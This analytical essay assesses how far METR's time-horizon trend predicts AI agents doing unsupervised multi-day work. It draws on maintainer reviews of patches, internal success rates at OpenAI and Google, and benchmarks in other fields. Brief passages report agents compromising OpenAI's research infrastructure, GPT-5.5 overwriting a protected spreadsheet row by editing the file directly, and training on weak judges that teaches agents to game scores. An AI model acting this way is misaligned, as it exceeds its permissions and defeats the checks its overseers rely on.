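### Code that passes tests but needs more work

METR has since studied automatic scoring more directly by having people review code that had passed automated checks. For the first comparison, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR then ran the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the human solutions, and examined the agent's code by hand to see whether a maintainer could merge it into the project.

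The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to merge. The passing solutions included too few tests of their own, and many lacked documentation, broke the project's formatting rules or contained poor code. METR estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

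With so few tasks, the true share of mergeable solutions could easily have been 10%. A supervising developer who spends 25 minutes repairing the agent's work instead of 75 minutes writing it from scratch saves 50 minutes, but someone who wanted to merge the work without reviewing it would have got nothing usable. The study did not test longer tasks, but if a third of the work also remained on those, an agent that passed the tests on a 16-hour task would leave a person more than five hours of work.

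METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026 and was much larger. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave the main reason for each request, such as a failure of the core function, damage to other code or poor code quality.

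Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. To avoid penalizing agents for rejections that human code would also get, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the rate at which maintainers would merge an agent's work was about 24 percentage points below its benchmark score.

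The agents had no chance to respond to the review, whereas a human developer would normally fix the problems and resubmit the patch. METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thought that better instructions might solve many of the problems. This is only partly reassuring for unsupervised work, because instructions can be reused once written, but each round of review requires someone to check in on the agent.

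### When rejection sets a ceiling

The studies also show a problem with treating automatic scoring as a constant factor. If maintainers reject a fixed share of the work that passes automatic scoring, the agent's rate of usable results cannot exceed the share they accept, however long its benchmark horizon becomes. The table again assumes a 40-hour benchmark horizon, a slope of 1 and a doubling every 3.6 months.

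| Share of passing work that is usable | Pass rate needed for 50% usable work | 50% horizon for usable work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 40 hours | None |
| 80% | 63% | 24 hours | 3 months |
| 60% | 83% | 8 hours | 8 months |
| 50% | 100% | None | No date |

At the acceptance rate in METR's second study, shown in the last row, an agent could pass the tests on every task and still deliver usable work only half the time. For the work to be usable 80% of the time, maintainers would have to accept more than 80% of what passes. A forecast for such work therefore depends on how quickly the acceptance rate rises, which METR's chart doesn't show.

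In the March study, the share of patches that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. This suggests slower progress on work that people judge, though METR called the result only suggestive and shakier than the others. It also can't be converted directly into a doubling time, because a percentage point means something different at 20% than at 70%. But it does include human judgment and models up to late 2025, unlike the comparison of cleaner and messier tasks.

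The patches mostly came from short tasks. On a two-day task, an agent makes many more design decisions that a maintainer could object to, so the acceptance rate may well be lower. But the agent also has more time to correct its work, if it can tell what the maintainer would dislike.

### METR's judgment tasks

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. The tasks included designing evaluations of AI and scoring philosophical arguments, and models scored the arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less time than the week-long checkable tasks that the best models can complete, so human time seems to be a poor guide to how hard this task is for models.

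Accounts of the evaluation designs don't quite agree. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, includes the staff's verdict that none of the designs was useful. But it also quotes METR's grade for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being something a researcher would use. The quoted grade places the best designs just above that standard, so they must have some merit, and "useless" is too strong. But the staff's verdict doesn't support calling them useful. Much depends on where METR set the standard, which Newsroom America's summary doesn't explain.

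The change over the year is probably more informative than the final grade. Models got noticeably better at a task that no program can score, which is evidence that progress on such work has not completely stalled. But the grades aren't measured in units of time, so going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could correspond to one doubling of the horizon or to five. A forecaster therefore can't extrapolate from the grades to a date, which METR's chart does allow for clean tasks.

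Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain difficult to establish. One reason is that human scoring takes a long time. If reviewers accept 50% of one model's results and 60% of its successor's, a researcher needs almost 400 reviews of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing that many small patches takes a few weeks. If each review is of a multi-day project and takes four hours, the total is about 1,600 hours for each model, and by then a newer model will be out.

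Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Why training may widen the gap

Reinforcement learning becomes far more expensive when people have to score the attempts. Suppose a developer needs a million scored attempts to train a skill. A program can score them for very little. Paying people $50 an hour to score them, at eight minutes per attempt, would cost $6.7 million. If each attempt were a long project that took two hours to review, the cost would be $100 million.

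The time it takes to score this work is as much of a problem as the money. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined and takes a long time to confirm. If a developer needs six months to find out whether a direction was good, the horizon on checkable tasks will have more than tripled by then.

Training on automatic scores can also fail to improve the parts of the work that the scores don't measure. If an agent is rewarded for patches that pass tests, it gets no extra reward for making the code easy for the next developer to understand. This fits METR's August 2025 study, where working code lacked tests and documentation. An agent trained this way could pass ever longer tasks while the unscored qualities of its work improve slowly or not at all.

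Developers can partly solve this problem by turning more of what people want into automated checks. A program can enforce formatting rules and measure test coverage, so maintainers' objections on those points may soon disappear. It is harder to write a program that checks whether a feature belongs in the project or whether the developer has solved the wrong problem.

A language model can also do the scoring. This is cheap and fast, and it works on any task that the model can judge well. But training against a poor judge teaches an agent to get high scores from that judge, whether or not the work is good. The weak results on philosophical arguments are a reason to doubt that models are ready to score tasks where the agent lacks good judgment, although they may be much better at judging code.

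The gap could also stay constant or shrink. Skills learned on checkable tasks, such as noticing a mistake and going back, should help with messy work too, and the improvement in evaluation design may be an example. So far, METR's comparison of cleaner and messier tasks suggests equal rates of progress, while its maintainer study suggests slower progress on work that people judge. The maintainer study is more relevant to unsupervised work because it measures whether someone would use the result. Its finding about the rate is still too uncertain to give a doubling time, so a forecaster who applies METR's 3.6-month doubling time to messy multi-day projects is making the more optimistic assumption that progress on them is equally fast.

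## Success rates on real assignments inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies now give much of their daily work to coding agents. Two companies have published how often the agents succeed, OpenAI in September and November 2026 and Google in October. The figures cover requests from people who needed the work done, so the tasks have many of the messy features that METR's tasks leave out.

### How OpenAI counted successes

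OpenAI took its data from ordinary use of coding agents in its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimates of how long a person would have needed. The estimates presumably came from the same classifier, and the September post mentions no timed human attempts to check them against.

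OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make its published success rate much too high or too low. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 43%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Open-ended work is probably the most affected, because its outcome is the hardest to establish from a log.

The September success rates include tasks on which a person helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI treats interventions as a sign of human steering but doesn't define them exactly. Clearing up a misunderstanding in the first minute would presumably count the same as rescuing the agent after five hours of wasted work, and watching the agent without finding anything to correct would probably not count.

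In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded without help. If more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved help in October, the 35% unaided rate would correspond to a total success rate above 70%. This comparison is speculative because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. It suggests that a little steering could make a big difference, and that agents useful to a researcher who is there to guide them could fail most of the time when left alone.

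### Large differences between types of work

Success rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
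| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure between August and October.

Falling demand for human help is evidence, independent of the classifier, that agents are good at technical questions. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Researchers who got useless answers from an agent would presumably have gone back to asking people.

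A multi-day project usually needs several kinds of work. Suppose an agent has to build a training environment, launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results. If the four stages succeeded independently at the rates above, the agent would complete the whole project less than 5% of the time. The true figure should be higher, because an agent that built the environment well would probably have a better chance of launching the run. But an agent that can't build a working environment will fail the project even if it is good at monitoring runs.

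### The 50% and 80% horizons on OpenAI's tasks

OpenAI's unaided success rates for March and October imply a 50% horizon that doubles about every five months. The rates also give a rough estimate of the 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly.

If we take the geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, a logistic curve fits each month's two success rates exactly. In March, the odds of success halved from 0.30 to 0.15 when the task length doubled, which gives a slope β of 1. In October, they fell from 0.85 to 0.54, a factor of 1.58, which gives a slope of 0.66.

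| Human time for the task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 81% |
| 2.8 hours (OpenAI's figure) | 23% | 46% |
| 5.7 hours (OpenAI's figure) | 13% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 21% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 13% |
| **50% horizon** | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| **80% horizon** | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, doubling every 19 months. If both trends continued, agents would complete half of OpenAI's two-day tasks on their own by the end of 2027, but wouldn't complete 80% of them until the end of 2035.

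The curve got flatter because almost all the improvement came on long tasks. Since March, the success rate has changed little on 15-minute jobs but has risen to about four times its earlier level on two-day jobs, which helps users who can discard the failed attempts. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with agents that finish one in five such tasks alone and more with help.

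The 80% estimate is far less reliable than the 50% one, because it lies more than three doublings below the shorter of the two measured lengths. Small changes in the published rates show how fragile it is:

| Rates used | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Two-day tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 51 min to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 min | End of 2035 |
| 32% instead of 35% on long tasks in October | 51 min to 2.3 hours | 13 to 28 min | Mid-2029 |
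| 15% instead of 13% on long tasks in March | 35 min to 2.2 hours | 6 to 16 min | End of 2028 |

This forecast isn't very useful, because assuming a slightly lower success rate on long tasks than OpenAI reported, as in the second row, moves the 80% date more than six years earlier. The lower rate makes the curve steeper, and a steeper curve predicts more success on short tasks.

Errors of two or three percentage points are quite possible. OpenAI's September chart could include rates based on as few as 50 sessions, and a 35% rate measured on 50 sessions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. A margin of three points would require roughly 1,000 sessions. The October rates may well come from many more than that, because agent use had grown so much, but the March rates are probably based on less data.

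The full charts cover more task lengths and months, so they are a better basis for estimating an 80% horizon. Naam used them in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and also got 16 minutes. But he had raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so the horizon without that adjustment must be below 16 minutes. The rough curve therefore slightly overestimates the October horizon. Agents apparently fail short tasks more often than their results on long tasks would suggest.

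Agents with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success can still be useful for longer work. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. People can value an agent this highly even if it fails at most long tasks, as long as they can spot the failures with little effort.

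### Naam's case against the benchmark forecasts

Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI and 41-fold gap at Google depend on horizons he estimated from benchmark scores. METR hasn't published an 80% horizon for every recent model, so he uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

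Google's figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Naam, Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of around nine minutes. The safety report concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and AI has not significantly accelerated the research process from end to end. METR came to a very different conclusion about Anthropic in November. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that the assessment of automation inside Google DeepMind is new, and complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the 217-page report meant.

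Naam's ratio depends partly on his rule of thumb, and an error of five ECI points in the conversion would double or halve it. Published 80% horizons for Claude Mythos Preview are three to four hours, and dividing these by OpenAI's 16 minutes gives a ratio of 12 to 15. But OpenAI's best models in October were presumably stronger than Mythos Preview, which dates from April, so the true ratio is probably between 12 and 33.

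Naam also claims that the gap is growing. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the company's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate of the trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year. At five points per doubling, 16.4 points a year means that the benchmark-based horizon doubles every 3.7 months and grows 3.8-fold between March and October. On the rough curve, the real 80% horizon grows 1.3-fold over the same period, so the gap between the two would have nearly tripled. If the benchmark-based 50% horizon grew equally fast, the gap at 50% would have widened only 1.4-fold.

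The gap seems to have widened at both success rates, but the evidence that it widened dramatically depends on the 80% horizon, which is the less certain of the two. Naam's comparison runs from June to October, four months in which the benchmark-based horizon should have doubled about once. Precise data is needed to tell one doubling from half a doubling. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't confirm that the gap is growing.

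### Changes in what researchers delegate

People who trust their agents more give them harder work. Agents at OpenAI ran for about 11 times as long per researcher in October as at the start of the company's data series, so they must have received many requests that researchers would earlier have handled themselves. If those requests were harder than earlier ones of the same length, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI says that delegating higher-level tasks has become more common, though high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in August.

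The mix of tasks has also shifted in a way that would raise agents' overall success rate even if the agents had not improved. In January, most agent output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring had grown notably, and agents now do best at these tasks. For example, if agents succeeded at 25% of coding tasks and 75% of other tasks throughout, a drop in coding from 80% to 60% of their tasks would raise overall success from 35% to 45%.

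OpenAI warned in November that the mix of tasks may have changed as models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Such a change could have raised or lowered the overall success rate. Monthly success rates for each type of work would remove much of this uncertainty.

Security measures introduced over the summer may also have affected the trend. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. These restrictions may have made it harder for agents to launch training runs, which would have lowered success rates in the middle of the period Naam studied. Documented work on safety and alignment also grew by 77% between January and September, so researchers may have been asking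 agents for different kinds of work by the end of the period.

### Vague and impossible requests

Some requests fail because nobody could carry them out. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is actually in another team's system, or may not provide a file that the work depends on. Like broken tasks in a benchmark, such requests cap the success rate. This cap matters most at high success thresholds such as 80%.

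Removing the impossible requests from the rough calculation raises the 80% horizon considerably. If 10% of requests are impossible, the horizon on the rest rose from 15 minutes in March to 26 in October. If 20% are impossible, it rose from 19 minutes to 44, doubling about every six months.

Naam says his conclusions don't change much under different assumptions about impossible requests. On the rough curve, the assumption does affect the growth rate of the 80% time horizon, but even assuming 20% of requests were impossible, the horizon on real assignments grew more slowly than the benchmark-based one.

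Removing vague requests as well would be wrong, because an agent working alone for days will have to handle them as a good colleague does, by asking what they mean or making a sensible guess. Failures caused by incomplete instructions are therefore evidence about unsupervised work. Impossible requests are different, because a person would fail at them too.

### Whose time the estimates describe

METR measures task length by how long workers with little context take, while a classifier reading OpenAI's logs may well estimate the time for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and notes that his gaps are larger. But correcting for a tenfold difference would leave only a threefold gap at OpenAI and a fourfold one at Google.

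METR's repository experiment suggests a slightly smaller correction. Outside contractors took about 80 minutes longer than maintainers on each of the short tasks. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would therefore take a newcomer around 96 minutes, and the nine-hour benchmark estimate would be five to six times too long instead of 33 times. At 50% success the correction is smaller, because 80 minutes is a smaller proportion of a 2.2-hour task. Forty hours would be about 11 times OpenAI's real horizon instead of 18 times.

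This correction helps explain the gap, but it doesn't make agents more useful to OpenAI, whose own researchers would still need only 16 minutes. It also applies only if the classifier estimated how long an insider would take, which is unclear from OpenAI's description of the lengths as the time "a human would take".

### Errors in the estimated lengths

If the classifier consistently rated tasks at half their true length, correcting the error would double both horizons and halve the gap. The growth rate would stay the same unless the error changed over time, for instance because OpenAI switched classifiers.

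Random errors are a bigger problem for the 80% horizon. If the classifier sometimes rates a ten-minute job at five hours, or the reverse, easy tasks end up in the long group and hard tasks in the short one. The success curve then looks flatter than it is, so the 80% horizon comes out too short. METR's data have the same weakness, but METR timed people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI apparently timed them on none.

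A classifier can also misjudge whether the work succeeded. If it accepts results that look finished but contain mistakes a researcher has to fix later, the real success rates are lower than OpenAI reported, and the real gap is larger than Naam's. The published figures don't rule this out.

Naam is right that agents do much worse on the companies' own work than on METR's tasks, because none of these corrections is likely to close the gap. The exact ratio matters less than he implies. If the gap is constant, a 33-fold gap would put agents only about ten months further behind on company work than a fivefold gap, at the recent pace. His claim that the gap is growing fast is more important, but the evidence for it is weaker. The 50% figures suggest that the gap is doubling in a little over a year.

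### Unpublished research questions

Most of the tasks in OpenAI's data start after a person has decided what to do. OpenAI's staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Some in pre-training said they had developed parts of their work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but was not at all sure this would last.

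*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), a small study, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 whole research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

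This doesn't contradict a one-week horizon on METR's tasks, since a conference paper usually takes people months. But the agents got through the engineering, so the length of the work probably didn't stop them. They failed when experts judged the research as a whole, a judgment that a program for scoring code can't make. The original authors may also judge other answers to their own questions harshly. Two questions are also a very small sample, since an agent whose work experts accept half the time would fail both a quarter of the time.

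## Transfer to work outside software

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that, by some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and that software accounts for a smaller share. Anyone who uses METR's chart to forecast multi-day work in accounting or nursing has to assume something about how progress in those fields compares with progress in programming.

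A field can differ from software in level (agents' horizons there are currently shorter) or in slope (horizons there take longer to double). As with messy work, a lower level delays the field by a fixed amount of time, while a longer doubling time leaves it further behind software every year.

### METR's comparison of fields in 2025

Much of the evidence on both questions comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. Its results cover models released up to about mid-2025, so they are now out of date.

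METR needed to know how long the tasks take people, but many benchmarks had no human timings. For competitive programming problems, Thomas Kwa of METR used his own times from practising for job interviews, which were about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. For a set of maths questions, he timed himself on 28. For OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer through its screen, METR took the lengths of recorded demonstrations and increased them because people fail over a quarter of the tasks.

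Many benchmarks also publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If half of a benchmark's tasks take people one minute, the other half take four, and an agent completes 80% of all the tasks, this method gives a horizon of 11 minutes, almost three times the length of the longest task. If the odds of failure actually tripled with each doubling, the horizon would be only six minutes. Horizons estimated this way are rough, especially for agents that score far above or below 50%.

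| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Computer use was therefore about two years behind the other office-type fields but improving about as fast. Self-driving was clearly improving more slowly. METR calculated its horizon from the distance Tesla cars covered before the driver had to take over, using data from driver surveys and tracking apps. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data, so the 20-month doubling time may reflect Tesla's progress more than the whole field's.

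For videos, length barely predicted difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR rejected this figure because questions about longer videos don't necessarily take more steps to answer. It also ran a small model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video, and the length of those parts made little or no difference either.

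The same caution applies to other work with long inputs. An agent that finds one clause in a 500-page contract has not done several days of legal work, even if reading the contract would take a person that long.

### Computer use in 2026

OSWorld's tasks take people a median of 112 seconds. According to Epoch AI, the best agent completed about 42% of them soon after METR's first paper appeared in 2025, and people completed about 73%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of the tasks in a corrected edition and the top system completed 90.2%.

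If every task took the median time and METR's assumed slope applied, the 50% horizon for computer use would have grown from about 80 seconds to 15 minutes. That is 3.5 doublings in roughly 15 months, or about one every four months. On this crude estimate, the computer-use horizon has kept pace with the software horizon but is still at least 60 times shorter than Claude Mythos Preview's horizon on software tasks. However, some of the increase may come from the corrections to the benchmark, and 15 minutes is far longer than most of its tasks take.

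*OSWorld 2.0* tests longer work directly. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and include some financial and administrative paperwork, such as insurance claims and visa applications. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading a policy, matching receipts to bank records and responding to an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the June 2026 paper, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. The same rough method gives Opus 4.8 a 50% horizon of about 20 minutes, close to the estimate from the short tasks.

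Even this may be too optimistic. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

Later results look much better but are hard to compare. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion, which would imply a horizon of about an hour, a threefold increase in about three months. But Anthropic reported the figure itself and had modified the tasks and grading, which could explain part of the increase.

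Developers often report partial scores instead, which give credit for each requirement the agent meets. Fable 5.1's partial score is 77.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Partial scores measure progress well but are a poor guide to unsupervised work. If an agent fills in three quarters of the fields in an expense claim correctly, a person still has to find and fix the others.

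Agents also lose much of their speed advantage when they work through a screen. Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, less than half the median human time. On the everyday online tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), people took a median of 266 seconds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took 577 and GLM-5, an open model, took 1,734. An agent that worked at half the speed of a person would need 32 hours to do two eight-hour days of human work.

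### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a much easier test of transfer, because it overlaps with software and METR's own suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons at 80% success on self-contained tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

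In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends.

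AISI couldn't tell whether these two models marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its suite had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Both models had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI sets low to keep models comparable. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

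Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten security professionals and found somewhat slower growth, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizons Lyptus measured have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, a quarter of Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks. A two-million-token limit may explain part of the difference.

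Time horizons in cybersecurity therefore seem to be growing about as fast as those in software, and to be at most a few times shorter. But these results come from isolated tasks. AISI also ran simulated attacks on two small company networks, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of the attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending the networks, and AISI says its results don't show how models would do against real systems with active defences.

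### Office documents and physical tasks

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 jobs involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The jobs took junior office workers 2.3 hours on average, and the longest took 8.35 hours. A program scored each finished file against about 20 requirements, took off points for unwanted changes, and gave zero to any file that failed a basic usability check.

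The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.9 out of 100 on average. Humans scored 27.8, even counting only the best of at least two attempts per job. Models did worse on longer jobs, and their scores fell more steeply than people's, so human time does seem to predict difficulty here.

These scores can't be turned into a useful time horizon because, if a score above 50 counted as success, even people would succeed on only 21% of the jobs, and GLM-5.2 on 14%. The comparison left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it probably understates what the best agents can do with office files.

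Agents do far worse at physical work. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The same model's horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours, roughly 60 times longer. The gap is about as large as the one for visual computer use, though one task can hardly represent all physical work.

Difficulty can also rise much faster with each extra step in some domains than in others. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) compares agents on websites, operating systems, databases and robot tasks. It describes robot agents that can reliably move one coloured block but fail completely once a task requires three steps in a row, while web agents can handle a similar number of steps.

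### Why software progress might carry over

Companies use the same general models for programming, mathematics and office work, so an agent that gets better at planning or at noticing its own mistakes should improve in many fields at once. METR's 2025 results fit this idea. Models' time horizons on software, maths and science questions were within a factor of about four of one another, and METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

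Agents can also turn other kinds of work into programming. Zhou and colleagues had one model, Kimi K2.6, do the office jobs in three ways. It scored 14.4 when it could only write code, 13.8 when it could also use the screen, and 0.8 when it could only use the screen. For work that produces a file, the software trend may be a better guide than the trend for visual computer use. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) mentions a less obvious example, agents that make 3D content by writing programs for modelling software and game engines.

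Working through code doesn't suit every task. On OSWorld's shorter office tasks, the same model did best with both methods (77.6%) and worst with code alone (55.6%). Code can also bypass the safeguards in ordinary programs. On one purchase-order task in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. A person using the spreadsheet program would probably have seen a warning.

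### Why it might not

AI progress in one domain can transfer badly to another. Computers surpassed the best chess players in 1997 but didn't surpass the best Go players until 2016. Epoch AI relays a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs would already have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. The calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but whatever the exact horizons were, a forecaster couldn't have used them to predict when AI could write software. Poor transfer is less of a worry for today's models, which aren't limited to one task as chess programs are.

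Perception has been the most visible obstacle for agents that use a screen. The original OSWorld paper reported inaccurate mouse clicks in over 75% of the failures it examined. Agents have since become much better at basic control, as their scores on the short tasks show, but they still struggle when the screen changes while they are thinking. In one booking task, an agent saw the button that closes a moving pop-up, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

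Missing context may be harder to overcome. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them, partly because, according to Epoch AI, an agent answering an email about a job doesn't know whether its user wants the job or what was said about it over lunch. A longer time horizon wouldn't supply this information. Someone would have to record it and give the agent access, which raises privacy and security problems. When agents can do this work therefore depends on how organisations change as well as on how quickly models improve.

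Slow feedback is probably the most serious obstacle for a long-range forecast, because it affects how fast time horizons grow. Training models on work that is slow to score is even harder in some other fields than in messy software projects. A lawyer, for example, may wait two years to learn whether an argument convinced a court.

METR's finding of similar slopes is weak evidence against this concern, because it comes mostly from fields where work can be scored quickly. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that its benchmarks hardly test. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. The only slow trend in the comparison was for driving, a physical task in which mistakes can have serious consequences.

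### A fixed delay and a growing lag

On the trend line that Malo and colleagues fitted to models since 2023, software horizons double every 129 days and reach one working week in December 2026. The table compares software with two invented fields. In the first, horizons are one-fiftieth as long as in software but double at the same rate. In the second, horizons are the same as in software in December 2026 but double once a year.

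| 50% horizon | Software | 50 times shorter, same pace | Same level in 2026, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | December 2026 | December 2028 | December 2026 |
| One month (167 hours) | September 2027 | September 2029 | January 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | December 2028 | December 2030 | August 2032 |

The first field's time horizon is 50 times shorter than software's, a gap of 5.6 doublings, so it is always two years behind. The slower field starts level with software, but it reaches a one-month horizon 16 months after software does and a one-year horizon almost four years after software does.

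Visual computer use resembles the first field. If its horizon was 15 to 20 minutes in the summer of 2026, it needs about seven more doublings to reach 40 hours. At the software pace, agents would reach 50% success on 40-hour benchmark tasks around the end of 2028. This assumes that they learn to keep track of information over much longer tasks than they can manage now.

The growth rate matters even more for physical work. Going from a two-minute horizon to two working days takes 8.9 doublings. Counting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, that would take until late 2028 at software's growth rate, but until 2040 at the rate of Tesla's self-driving software. The two-minute horizon is a single estimate for making coffee, which isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

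## From completing long tasks to working without check-ins

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should finish half of the week-long tasks that METR gives it. A manager can't decide from this figure alone whether to check the agent's work after a day, after a week or only at the end. The right interval also depends on how long a check takes, how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how much harm a missed mistake would do.

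### A five-day job with and without daily review

Suppose a job would take a person five days, and an agent has a 0.8 probability of completing each day's share correctly. If nobody checks the work until the end, the whole job succeeds 0.8^5 = 33% of the time. With a constant hazard rate, this agent would have a 50% time horizon of about 25 hours, so it does multi-day work by METR's measure.

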